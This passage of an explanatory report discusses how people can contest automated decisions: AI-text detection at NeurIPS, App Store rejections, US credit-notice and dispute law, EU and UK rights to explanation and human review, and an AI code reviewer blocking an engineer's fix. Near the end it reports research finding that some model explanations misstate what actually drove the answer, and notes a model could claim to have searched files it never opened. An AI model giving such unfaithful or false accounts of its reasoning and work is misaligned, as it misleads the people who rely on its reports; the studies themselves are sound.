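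The NeurIPS case is harder, because the organisers used a score to enforce a rule about how people had worked. The rule allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", terms that the chairs call ambiguous. The organisers ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text AI produced. They rejected 77 papers solely for scoring 0.9 or more. The AI system in effect decided those cases, although people had chosen the threshold. The other 101 outright rejections were based on a lower score and other evidence, such as a declaration that the authors had not used AI.

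The chairs took some care to avoid false accusations. They tried the detector on passages from ten older papers, and it flagged none of the uses that the policy permitted. They also had it judge shorter passages than it does by default, which cut the share of submissions scoring 0.9 or more from 42.7% to 12.7%, for the same papers under the same rule. Audits had put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%, but that figure covers only whether AI wrote the text, not how much AI editing counts as "peripheral".

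Only authors with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and no other evidence against them could defend themselves. They had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI and had checked the result afterwards. The chairs argued that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of drawing finer distinctions, which is a serious point when volunteers run the process. Still, it is odd that an author who scored 0.88 could submit a version history while one who scored 0.92 could not, even if the two histories were exactly alike.

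ICLR used AI-text detectors much more cautiously on its peer reviews. When two detectors judged that AI had written an entire review, the conference notified the area chair, the senior volunteer overseeing that paper. The area chair weighed this as one possible sign of a poor review. A flagged review could still stand if it was useful.

### App Store rejections and appeals

Apple reviews every app and update before it appears on the App Store. In 2025 it reviewed 9,100,620 submissions and rejected 2,093,244, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Submissions were up 17% from the 2024 figure in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) attributes a surge in submissions to AI development tools.

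Every submission to Apple's App Store goes through automated and human review. The software looks for malicious patterns, compares apps with one another and flags suspicious changes in updates, so reviewers know where to look. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under the EU's Digital Services Act, states that Apple never removes an app from the store based on automated tools alone. Apple doesn't publish error rates for the software, and PPC Land (2026) reports Apple's reasoning that error rates don't apply when a human makes the decision. That reasoning holds only if reviewers regularly reject mistaken flags, and the published figures don't show whether they do.

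A rejected developer can change the app and resubmit it, or dispute the decision before Apple's App Review Board. Some guidelines leave more room for argument than others. The largest group of rejections, about 1.35 million, falls under "performance", which includes unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions. Developers can usually check those complaints themselves. About 416,000 rejections cite the design guidelines, which also cover copycats, spam and apps that do too little to be accepted. (One rejection can cite several guidelines.) Two experienced reviewers could disagree about whether an app is too similar to another or does too little.

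Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection. Many developers presumably fixed a real fault, so this figure isn't a count of wrongful rejections. Apple doesn't separate fixed submissions from cases in which a reviewer reversed the decision, and its report doesn't count appeals against rejections.

Apple does count appeals over apps it removed from the store. Developers filed 26,305 of these in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, equal to about 1.6% of the appeals. Apple says most appeals fail because it removes most of these apps for fraud or illegality. In the EU, the law requires a complaints process, and PPC Land reports 828 complaints about removals or reduced visibility in the first half of 2026. Apple fully reversed its decision in 236 of these cases and partly reversed it in 32, or 32% in all. The EU figures may cover a different mix of decisions, including removed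 user reviews, so they don't show that Apple treats European developers more generously.

Neither rate measures how often Apple wrongly rejects a new app. A developer who is told that an app does too little has no way to prove otherwise, and may well find it quicker to add a feature than to argue. If Apple then accepts the app, the app counts as approved after rejection, even if the first version should have passed.

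## Legal rights to reasons and human review for borrowers and workers

Most people whose apps or papers fail a check can challenge the result only as far as the organisation allows. Borrowers have firmer rights. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a loan officer or a scoring formula made the decision. European law later added a right to have a person review some automated decisions, and the EU and the UK now apply versions of it to work. An engineer whose code is blocked needs much the same things as a refused borrower, though no legislature had code review in mind when it passed these laws. Both need to know what counted against them and to be able to correct it if it is wrong.

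### The notice that American lenders must send

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. In 1976, Congress added a requirement that lenders give reasons for any "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains.

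Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days to tell a loan applicant its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. It also has 30 days to notify the applicant if it refuses an incomplete application, though it may instead ask in writing for the missing information. If it offers a different loan and the applicant doesn't accept, it has 90 days from the offer to send a notice. When two people apply together, the lender has to notify only one of them.

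The notice must be in writing and include the decision, the lender's name and address, a statement of the law against discrimination and the name of the agency that oversees the lender. It must also either give the lender's specific reasons or explain that the nurse can ask for them. She has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to reply. Businesses with revenue above $1 million have a weaker right, and get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

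The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its refusal. Under Regulation B, it can't just say that the nurse fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. Either answer would only repeat the refusal. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must match the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the nurse can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

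Many lenders use a formula first and a loan officer second. These lenders must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passed the formula and the officer then refused her, the lender can't cite the formula as the reason. If the formula put her in a grey area and the officer refused her, the reasons must come from both stages.

A formula adds up points, so it isn't obvious which factor caused a refusal. The interpretation allows several ways to choose which factors to report. A lender can compare the nurse's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest behind. The two methods give different results in the invented scorecard below, where the pass mark is 200.

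| Factor | Nurse's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 30 |
| Income | 40 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 35 | 25 | 28 | 18 |
| Age of car | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 205 | 55 | 228 | 78 |

A lender that gives two reasons would report length of residence and payment history under the first method, but payment history and income under the second. Both notices would be lawful and accurate, but the nurse would draw different conclusions from them about what to do next. The first notice is probably more useful to her, because it compares her with people who only just passed. She couldn't tell from either notice how far she is from passing.

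The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" and leave her to work out that she hasn't lived at her address for long enough. A borrower can usually guess what such a short reason means, but the engineer with the blocked payment fix could not do much with the words "permission checks".

The notice also gives the nurse no right to a second decision. She can call the lender and argue, but ECOA requires only that the lender explain the refusal and leaves it to the lender whether to reconsider or have a person review the case. Congress still expected explanations to discourage discrimination, because lenders would have to account for their refusals, and to give applicants a chance to correct false information the lender had relied on.

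### Correcting the credit file

An older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, lets borrowers correct some of that information. It covers the agencies that collect records of people's debts and payments and sell them to lenders. A lender that relied on an outside source has to disclose this, so the nurse knows there is a file to check. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. The borrower can use the act's dispute procedure if the lender bought the record from a reporting agency, but has no agency to complain to if they supplied it themselves with the application.

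The U.S. Code sets out the procedure in *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. Suppose the nurse's file lists a payment as missed when she made it on time. If she tells the agency, it has to investigate free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends further relevant information during that time. Within five business days, it must send her complaint and all the relevant information she supplied to the company that reported the missed payment. The agency must also consider her evidence itself. It can drop a dispute that it reasonably finds frivolous, but then it has to give her its reasons and identify any information it would need to investigate.

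If the entry is wrong or incomplete, or if the agency can't verify it, the agency must delete or correct it, so the nurse doesn't have to prove that she paid. The agency can't restore a deleted entry unless the company that supplied it certifies that it is accurate and complete, and the agency must then notify her. She can also have the agency tell anyone who received her report in the past six months about the deletion, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment purposes.

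If the agency sides with the other company, she can add a short statement to her file, and later reports must include it or a summary. This remedy is weak because lenders don't have to give the statement any weight, and a formula may not include it as an input.

The agency investigates its own file, largely by asking the company that supplied the disputed entry, so the procedure is closer to reconsideration than to an appeal. It also covers only facts, so the nurse can't use it to argue that the lender gives too much weight to one missed payment. Even if she wins, the refusal stands until she applies again or persuades the lender to reconsider.

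### American rules since 2025

Machine learning made the duty to give reasons harder to meet, because a lender may not know which of several hundred inputs led to a refusal. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce the law, states that a lender may not use a model if that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. Some lenders use separate software to estimate why a model rejected an applicant. A footnote warns that these estimates are approximations and that the lender must be able to check them.

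The CFPB (2023) issued a second circular the following year on the checklists of common reasons in its sample forms. A lender could not tick the nearest item if it wasn't the real reason. For example, if the lender had cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably have been too vague.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists a circular on what counts as a reasonable investigation of a credit-file dispute. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, counted 67 withdrawn documents and advised lawyers on how to keep using them in court.

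Despite the withdrawals, Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific principal reasons, and the official interpretation still requires those reasons to match the factors scored. Neither exempts complicated models, so a court could reach the 2022 circular's conclusion on its own. But a lender with an opaque model now has less reason to expect enforcement by the bureau.

Two rules from 2026 limit what people can do with the reasons lenders give. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of 22 April removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking factor that disproportionately shut out a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives its effective date as 21 July 2026. The nurse can still find out that length of residence counted against her, but under the new rule she can't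 argue that the factor is unlawful merely because it disadvantages people of one national origin. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court. The other rule, of 1 May, dropped a requirement for lenders to report why they refused small businesses. Each business can still obtain its own reasons, but outsiders have lost a way to compare reasons across thousands of refusals.

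Colorado is moving in the opposite direction. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct it. A full list of the data would not by itself show which items mattered, and customers could miss the one wrong entry if the list is very long. Colorado also has a procedure for requesting human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's newly adopted rules specify when a company may decline such a request.

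### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

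A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This is much closer to an appeal than anything in American lending law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception so that a company could use it even if a human could have made the same decision.

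The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company can put an employee at the end of the process and say that the employee decides. The EU's Court of Justice considered one version of this argument in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German company, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the predictions to banks. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA.

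If that were right, the applicant could have got very little from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain and the bank could not have explained a score it didn't understand. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

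The ruling leaves open how much reliance is too much. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it, while one that weighs the score against several other factors, and often departs from it, probably doesn't. Records of how often staff disagree with the score would be better evidence than a policy allowing them to.

### How much of the logic a person can demand

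The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this entitled people to an explanation of their individual case. The Court largely settled the question in February 2025, in Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun and Bradstreet, which would not disclose how the check worked, saying this was a trade secret.

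The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since most people could not use either. It might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

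A company also cannot refuse access just by invoking a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access that would expose a trade secret, and the Court ruled out such blanket exclusions.

These rulings give Europeans a better explanation than the nurse would get, but only for decisions that meet the conditions of Article 22. If a lender's staff actually make the decision, the lender has no duty under these provisions to explain the score. Regulation B's duty to explain covers both human and automated refusals.

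### Reasons and human review at work

Article 22 applies to workers as well as borrowers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation. They had to go to court to get it, which is hard for a worker who has just lost their income.

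The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery apps, a faster way to get reasons and a review. It covers the self-employed as well as employees. It also covers decisions that an automated system supports as well as those it makes, which avoids most disputes over whether a decision was "solely" automated. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that significantly affects them, and the platform must provide a contact person with the authority and training to discuss it. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

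Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive generally binds private companies only through that law, so workers in countries that missed the deadline may have to wait.

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of employers. Its Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those intended for assessing creditworthiness, for decisions about promotion or dismissal, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since delayed the rules for these systems, including the provisions that define them, until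 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't cover Article 86 itself, but the right depends on that definition, so it probably has little practical effect until then.

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may automate significant decisions more freely unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must still inform the person, let them put their side, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful has to consider how far profiling produced the result. This test improves on the bare word "solely", because an employee who clicks "confirm" on every case is plainly not meaningfully involved. It doesn't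 settle how much time, information or independence the employee needs, which depends partly on evidence about how human reviewers behave.

### Whether a blocked pull request qualifies

Almost none of these rights would help the engineer whose payment fix is stuck.

| Law | What the law covers | One blocked pull request | Blocks that feed into pay or dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA (US) | Refusing or worsening credit | No | No |
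| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Reports from outside agencies | No | Perhaps, if an outside agency supplies a score |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Almost certainly not | Yes, if no person really decides |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Work through digital labour platforms | Perhaps, if the platform refuses to pay | Yes, for platform workers |
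| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Significant decisions based on high-risk systems | No | Probably, from December 2027 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Almost certainly not | Yes, if human involvement isn't meaningful |

Under the GDPR, the engineer could meet two of the three conditions. An AI reviewer's finding may well be personal data, even though it is about code. In Nowak (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's answers were the trainee's personal data, and a reviewer's comments on a named engineer's work are fairly similar. The block may also be solely automated, as it reportedly is at OpenAI. But it has no legal effect on the engineer, and an afternoon's delay is much less serious than losing a loan or a job. The block may seriously harm the customers whom the shop is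 charging twice, but none of these laws gives them a say in code review.

Nowak also limits the right to correct personal data. A candidate can't use it to change a wrong answer after an exam, although it might help if somebody had mixed up the exam scripts. By the same logic, an engineer could use it to insist that the record show the right author, but not to overturn the AI reviewer's opinion of the code.

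A freelance programmer who gets jobs through a platform is in a different position, because the platform may refuse to pay if an AI system rejects the finished code. Where the directive is in force, the programmer would then be entitled to written reasons and could demand a review.

Employees' legal position changes when blocks count against them personally. Suppose the shop's managers receive a dashboard that ranks engineers by how often the AI reviewer blocks them, and dismiss those blocked most often. Each block had too little effect on its own to trigger Article 22, but the dismissal has legal effects. If the managers simply follow the ranking, the dismissal is in substance automated. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking itself might even count as the decision, particularly if an outside vendor produces it and the shop can't explain it. The AI Act may apply too, because a shop that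 evaluates staff with a tool intended only for finding faults in code could take on the legal duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

American employees have less protection. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB took the view that the Fair Credit Reporting Act can cover scores that outside companies sell to employers for hiring and promotion decisions. That reading would have given an engineer the right to dispute errors in the score. The bureau withdrew that circular with the others, though the act still covers reports for employment purposes. Either way, the act would not cover a ranking that the shop compiles itself from its own records.

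Blocks can affect an appraisal even if nobody counts them. Where managers set a target for merged pull requests, every wrongful block makes the target harder to meet, and the appraisal shows only that the engineer merged less. Like the developer of a rejected app, an engineer may also give in and change good work. The record then contains a fault that the engineer appears to have admitted and fixed. By the time the engineer has a legal right to contest a dismissal, there may be a year of such entries, and it could be impossible to reconstruct what each one was about.

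An employer can avoid much of this by keeping the AI reviewer's findings out of appraisals. If it does use them, it needs to let authors contest each block at the time, even one they have already worked around.

### Rules a software team could adopt

A team can copy the parts of these laws that work even if no law requires it to. The easiest to copy is the ban on empty reasons. "This change failed the security review" is as uninformative as "you did not reach the qualifying score", and a team could refuse to let its AI reviewer block a change with only that explanation. The reviewer would have to give the few findings that led to the block and leave out lesser remarks. When several models take part, as at Cloudflare, the reasons should come from the stage that made the decision. The team should also require the reviewer to describe how the fault would cause harm, which is more than Regulation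 B asks for.

The 2022 circular's warning about approximations also applies here. A language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its verdict, so a team needs a way to test whether its stated reasons actually led to the verdict.

Some rules have to stay confidential. For example, a security team may not want every employee to read the patterns it uses to catch malicious code. The approach in Dun and Bradstreet Austria would suit this situation fairly well. The code's author would get an explanation of what the reviewer objected to, and an independent engineer would see the rest and decide how much more the author needs to know.

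Deadlines need more adjustment. Thirty days would be useless to a shop that is charging customers twice. The Platform Work Directive is a better model. It requires reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and an AI reviewer can easily meet that deadline by giving its reasons along with the block. People to reply to the author's objection are scarcer. A team might promise a reply within an hour for an urgent fix and within a working day for anything else.

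It also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. In a credit-file dispute, an entry that the agency can't verify comes off the file. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which holds the records, and gives it a reason to check them. Copying this rule directly would be risky, because an author could get a real security hole merged by waiting for the deadline to pass. A safer version would send unanswered disputes to a named senior engineer, who must either confirm the finding or lift the block. The author would still not have to prove that the code is harmless.

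The route for correcting facts would help most with the payment fix, because the engineer needs to be able to submit the gateway's code and have someone consider it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop about automated decisions by the US government, recommends a right of this kind. If the law grants a benefit on grounds of "medical necessity", applicants should be able to show that necessity with evidence that the software doesn't use. For the shop, the equivalent question is whether a stranger could cancel a payment, and a missing check inside one function is only evidence about that.

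Correcting the facts doesn't help an author who accepts them but thinks the rule is bad. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation for *Two Means to an End Goal*. The experts stressed that explanations and challenges achieve little if the policy behind a system is flawed. Cloudflare's engineers can raise that complaint through the company's procedure for proposing and revising its written standards. A team without such a procedure will probably see the same objection repeatedly in disputes about individual blocks.

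Finally, a correction has to last. Once somebody has confirmed that the gateway checks permissions, the AI reviewer should not raise the same finding on the next commit unless a person certifies that something has changed. Similarly, a credit agency can't restore a deleted entry on its own authority. If the original block has reached a manager's dashboard, the team should send the correction there too.

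## What an explanation lets a blocked person prove

Someone has to show that a block was wrong before anyone can correct it, and the person whose work was blocked usually has only the explanation to start from. The engineer with the payment fix could use it to change the code so that it passes, to decide whether objecting is worth the time, or to show that the block was a mistake. An explanation can be excellent for one of these purposes and useless for another. If the explanation is "Add a permission check to this function", the engineer knows exactly how to get the fix merged but can't use it to show that the fix was already safe. To decide whether to object, the engineer would want to know which code the AI reviewer had read.

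### How to pass next time

Much of the research on explaining automated decisions concerns the counterfactual explanation, the kind that the EU's Court of Justice thought might be enough in Dun and Bradstreet Austria. It describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the usual definition:

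*x*′ = arg min *d*(*x*, *x*′) such that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the real input, *f* is the system that decides, and *d* measures how far apart two inputs are. *x*′ is the input closest to *x* that would have led to a different decision.

Suppose the nurse from the credit examples tries another lender. This one takes her income in thousands of dollars, subtracts twice her debts, and approves anyone who scores at least 20. She earns $40,000 and the lender's records show debts of $12,000, so she scores 40 − 24 = 16. She would pass if she owed $10,000 or earned $44,000. If the lender measures changes in dollars, the smallest change that gets her approved is to owe $2,000 less. But it might divide each change by how much that figure typically varies among its customers, say $10,000 for income and $4,000 for debts. The extra income then counts as 0.4 and the lower debt as 0.5, so the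 smallest change is to earn more.

Either answer tells her how to pass next time. But suppose she really owes $9,000 and the lender's record is out of date. Her true score is 22, and she should have got the loan. If the lender tells her she would have passed with debts of $10,000, she will see at once that something is wrong. If it tells her she would have passed with an income of $44,000, she will probably look for extra shifts.

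In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) discuss a similar case, in which a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant. They conclude that the bank would do better to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

### Enough to reopen a case, or enough to reverse it

Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which means changing a future decision, from contesting, which means undoing a past one. The two require different facts. Advice on recourse has to concern things a person can change, such as their debts, whereas a challenge often concerns things they can't change and that should never have counted, such as race or age.

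Huang and Grote also separate two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that somebody ought to review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They call a decision contestable when people get enough information to meet the triggering standard.

One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who did badly on the personality tests that a hiring algorithm used. To build a case, Behm needed to know that better test results would have led to an interview. To win it, he also had to show that the disorder had lowered his results and had no bearing on the work. An explanation such as "You would have been offered an interview if you were white" might be enough on its own, since it shows that the decision depended on something the employer is not allowed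 to consider.

An employer has little reason to volunteer that sentence. Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and the employer can pick a harmless one, such as a missing qualification. Requiring it to disclose every suspicious one takes a lot of work, because discrimination may appear only when characteristics are combined. A model might refuse a Black woman and still refuse her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were both. With ten such characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check. Huang and Grote would instead let people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. Unlimited questions could expose private data or let someone reconstruct the model.

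Programmers can already ask such questions by editing their code and submitting it again. Limiting resubmissions makes sense here too, but for a different reason. With enough attempts, a programmer could find a version that keeps the fault and gets past the reviewer.

The two standards fit the payment fix well. A message that the gateway checks permissions, with a link to its code, shows a serious possibility of error and should be enough to get a person to look at the case. It doesn't meet the overturn standard until somebody has read that code. Under the triggering standard, a busy software team may produce more disputes in a week than its security engineers can read, a problem that matters less in Huang and Grote's examples.

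### Four levels of proof

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what a person would have to show to get a decision reversed by the decision maker's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can only estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, so it approves those above some threshold. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the applicant's true details, properly weighed, put that chance above the threshold. Two weaker grounds for reversal show only that the system makes a mistake about some similar case.

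| Level, strongest first | What the person shows | In the payment example | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the facts | No stranger can cancel a payment | Evidence that the system didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't follow from the correct inputs | The reviewer read an old version of the file | Corrected inputs; disagreement among equally good models |
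| Somewhere contestability | The system decides some similar case wrongly | The reviewer would wrongly block, or wrongly pass, a slightly different fix | Counterfactual explanations |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The system's estimate is off in some similar case | The reviewer overrates the risk of a similar function | Estimates of how much each factor counted |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations reach only the two lower levels. As an illustration, they trained a model on records of 1,000 German borrowers. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Borrowing more hardly makes repayment more likely, so the two requests presumably deserve the same decision, and the model must be wrong about one of them. But it could be wrong about the larger request, and perhaps it should have refused both.

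That logic holds for any model, however good. The example is a poor guide to how often real explanations reveal such oddities, because its model was deliberately crude. It was right about 68% of the applicants it was tested on, and 70% of the people in the data were good risks, so approving everybody would have been more accurate.

The argument also covers only mistakes of fact, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation can do more if the complaint is that the system broke a rule about what it may consider. Suppose the shop's AI reviewer blocks a change from a junior engineer and passes the identical change from a senior one. The team should throw out the block without waiting to learn whether the code is safe. It should then order a fresh review, because the code may still be unsafe.

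Correcting an input is the most straightforward way to reach the higher levels, because the blocked person doesn't have to argue about whether the model is any good. If the nurse proves that she owes $9,000, and the lender's model approves someone who owes $9,000, the lender can't keep refusing her without contradicting its own model.

The gateway is a different kind of evidence, because the AI reviewer never saw it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue for using such evidence with a proof that an ideal decision maker who considers more evidence will not, on average, make more errors. As stated, this is guaranteed only if the decision maker's threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and has 100 applicants who look alike, of whom 92 will repay. It approves them all and makes 8 errors. Further evidence then splits them into 50 people with a 99% chance and 50 with an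 85% chance. The lender now refuses the second group and makes about 43 errors, nearly all of them by refusing people who would have repaid.

The lender is still better off by its own standards, since a 90% threshold makes sense only if a bad loan costs it nine times as much as a wrongful refusal. The proof works with the errors weighted that way. But if a team fears missed defects much more than delays, giving its reviewer more to read could increase wrongful blocks.

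Another difficulty is that the proof assumes the decision maker sees the same kinds of evidence for everybody, but people contesting a decision choose what to send. For example, a borrower will send a payslip and leave out gambling debts. The engineer's evidence is less open to this kind of selection, because a security engineer can read the whole gateway, not just the part the author quotes.

### When reviewers disagree

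Two models can perform equally well overall and still disagree about a particular person. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 80 refuse the nurse while 20 approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 20 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the smaller share is a lower limit on the chance that a model picked at random from such a procedure gets a person's case wrong.

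The 80 to 20 split shows that the lender could easily have decided the other way, for reasons that have nothing to do with her. That is a good reason for a person to review the case, and at 50 to 50 a refusal that nobody had reviewed would be hard to defend. The split doesn't show that her refusal has at least a 20% chance of being wrong, because if she really is a bad risk, the 80 models that refused her were all right. Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement between models as one kind of evidence that can justify a reversal. In Huang and Grote's terms, it seems to meet the triggering standard more often than the overturn standard.

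A software team can easily get similar evidence by running the AI reviewer on the same commit several times, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If the reviewer reports a fault in only two of ten runs, the finding is shaky. If it reports the fault in all ten, the finding is stable but could still be wrong. Ten reviews of the payment fix would probably all report the missing check, because none of them could see the gateway, and another company's model would lack the same file.

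The team also has to stop authors from rerunning the review until their work passes. If a reviewer catches a certain fault in 80% of runs, an author who tries five times has a 67% chance of at least one pass. The team should therefore fix the number of runs beforehand and count all of them. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly say that lenders should choose the comparison models at random and without reference to the applicant.

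### A notice that an author can test

The invented notice below gives the engineer much more to check than a vague one such as "Security problem found".

| Part | Text of the notice | What the engineer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Functions that cancel payments MUST run only for callers with permission | Point out that the rule doesn't require the check to be inside the function |
| Line | auth/cancel_charge.py, line 27 | Confirm that the reviewer read the current version |
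| Claimed failure | A customer can cancel another customer's payment by sending its number | Try it |
| Evidence | No permission check found in this repository. Other repositories not searched. Code not run | See that the gateway is missing |
| What would refute it | A request without permission that fails before it reaches line 27 | Produce one |

The rule matters because the engineer may accept everything else in the notice and still think the change should pass. In their position paper *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people need this kind of justification to decide whether to accept or contest a decision.

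The line about evidence is the most useful one for this engineer. The language model should not write it unaided, because it could list files as searched when it never opened them. The program that runs the reviewer logs what the model read and can fill in the list from that log.

A failing test or a fault that anyone can reproduce is better evidence than a written explanation. A language model can write a convincing paragraph about a security hole whether or not the hole exists. If it instead supplies a short program that cancels a stranger's payment on a test copy of the shop, a colleague can run the program and see what happens, without having to trust the model or judge how well it writes.

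The test still has to resemble real use. A program that calls the new function directly would cancel the payment every time, because it skips the gateway. A fair test sends the request the way a customer's would arrive, and the gateway would reject it. The rejection would be strong evidence for the engineer, but a security engineer should also check that no other route leads to the function, because one failed attack doesn't rule out all attacks. A single successful attack under realistic conditions would be enough to prove the engineer wrong.

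Some legitimate findings, such as a warning that a design won't cope with growth, can't come with a test. A team could let its AI reviewer block only when it can reproduce the fault, and have it comment on everything else. This would cut wrongful blocks considerably but let through some serious faults that are hard to trigger on demand, such as those that appear only under heavy load.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

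An AI reviewer's stated reason may have had little to do with its verdict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by asking whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short cases, such as a description of a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

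(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own workings.

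But Mayne and colleagues report that, for some models, between 6% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models wrongly predicted the model's next answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. An author who relied on the stated principle would have been badly misled about what the model would accept.

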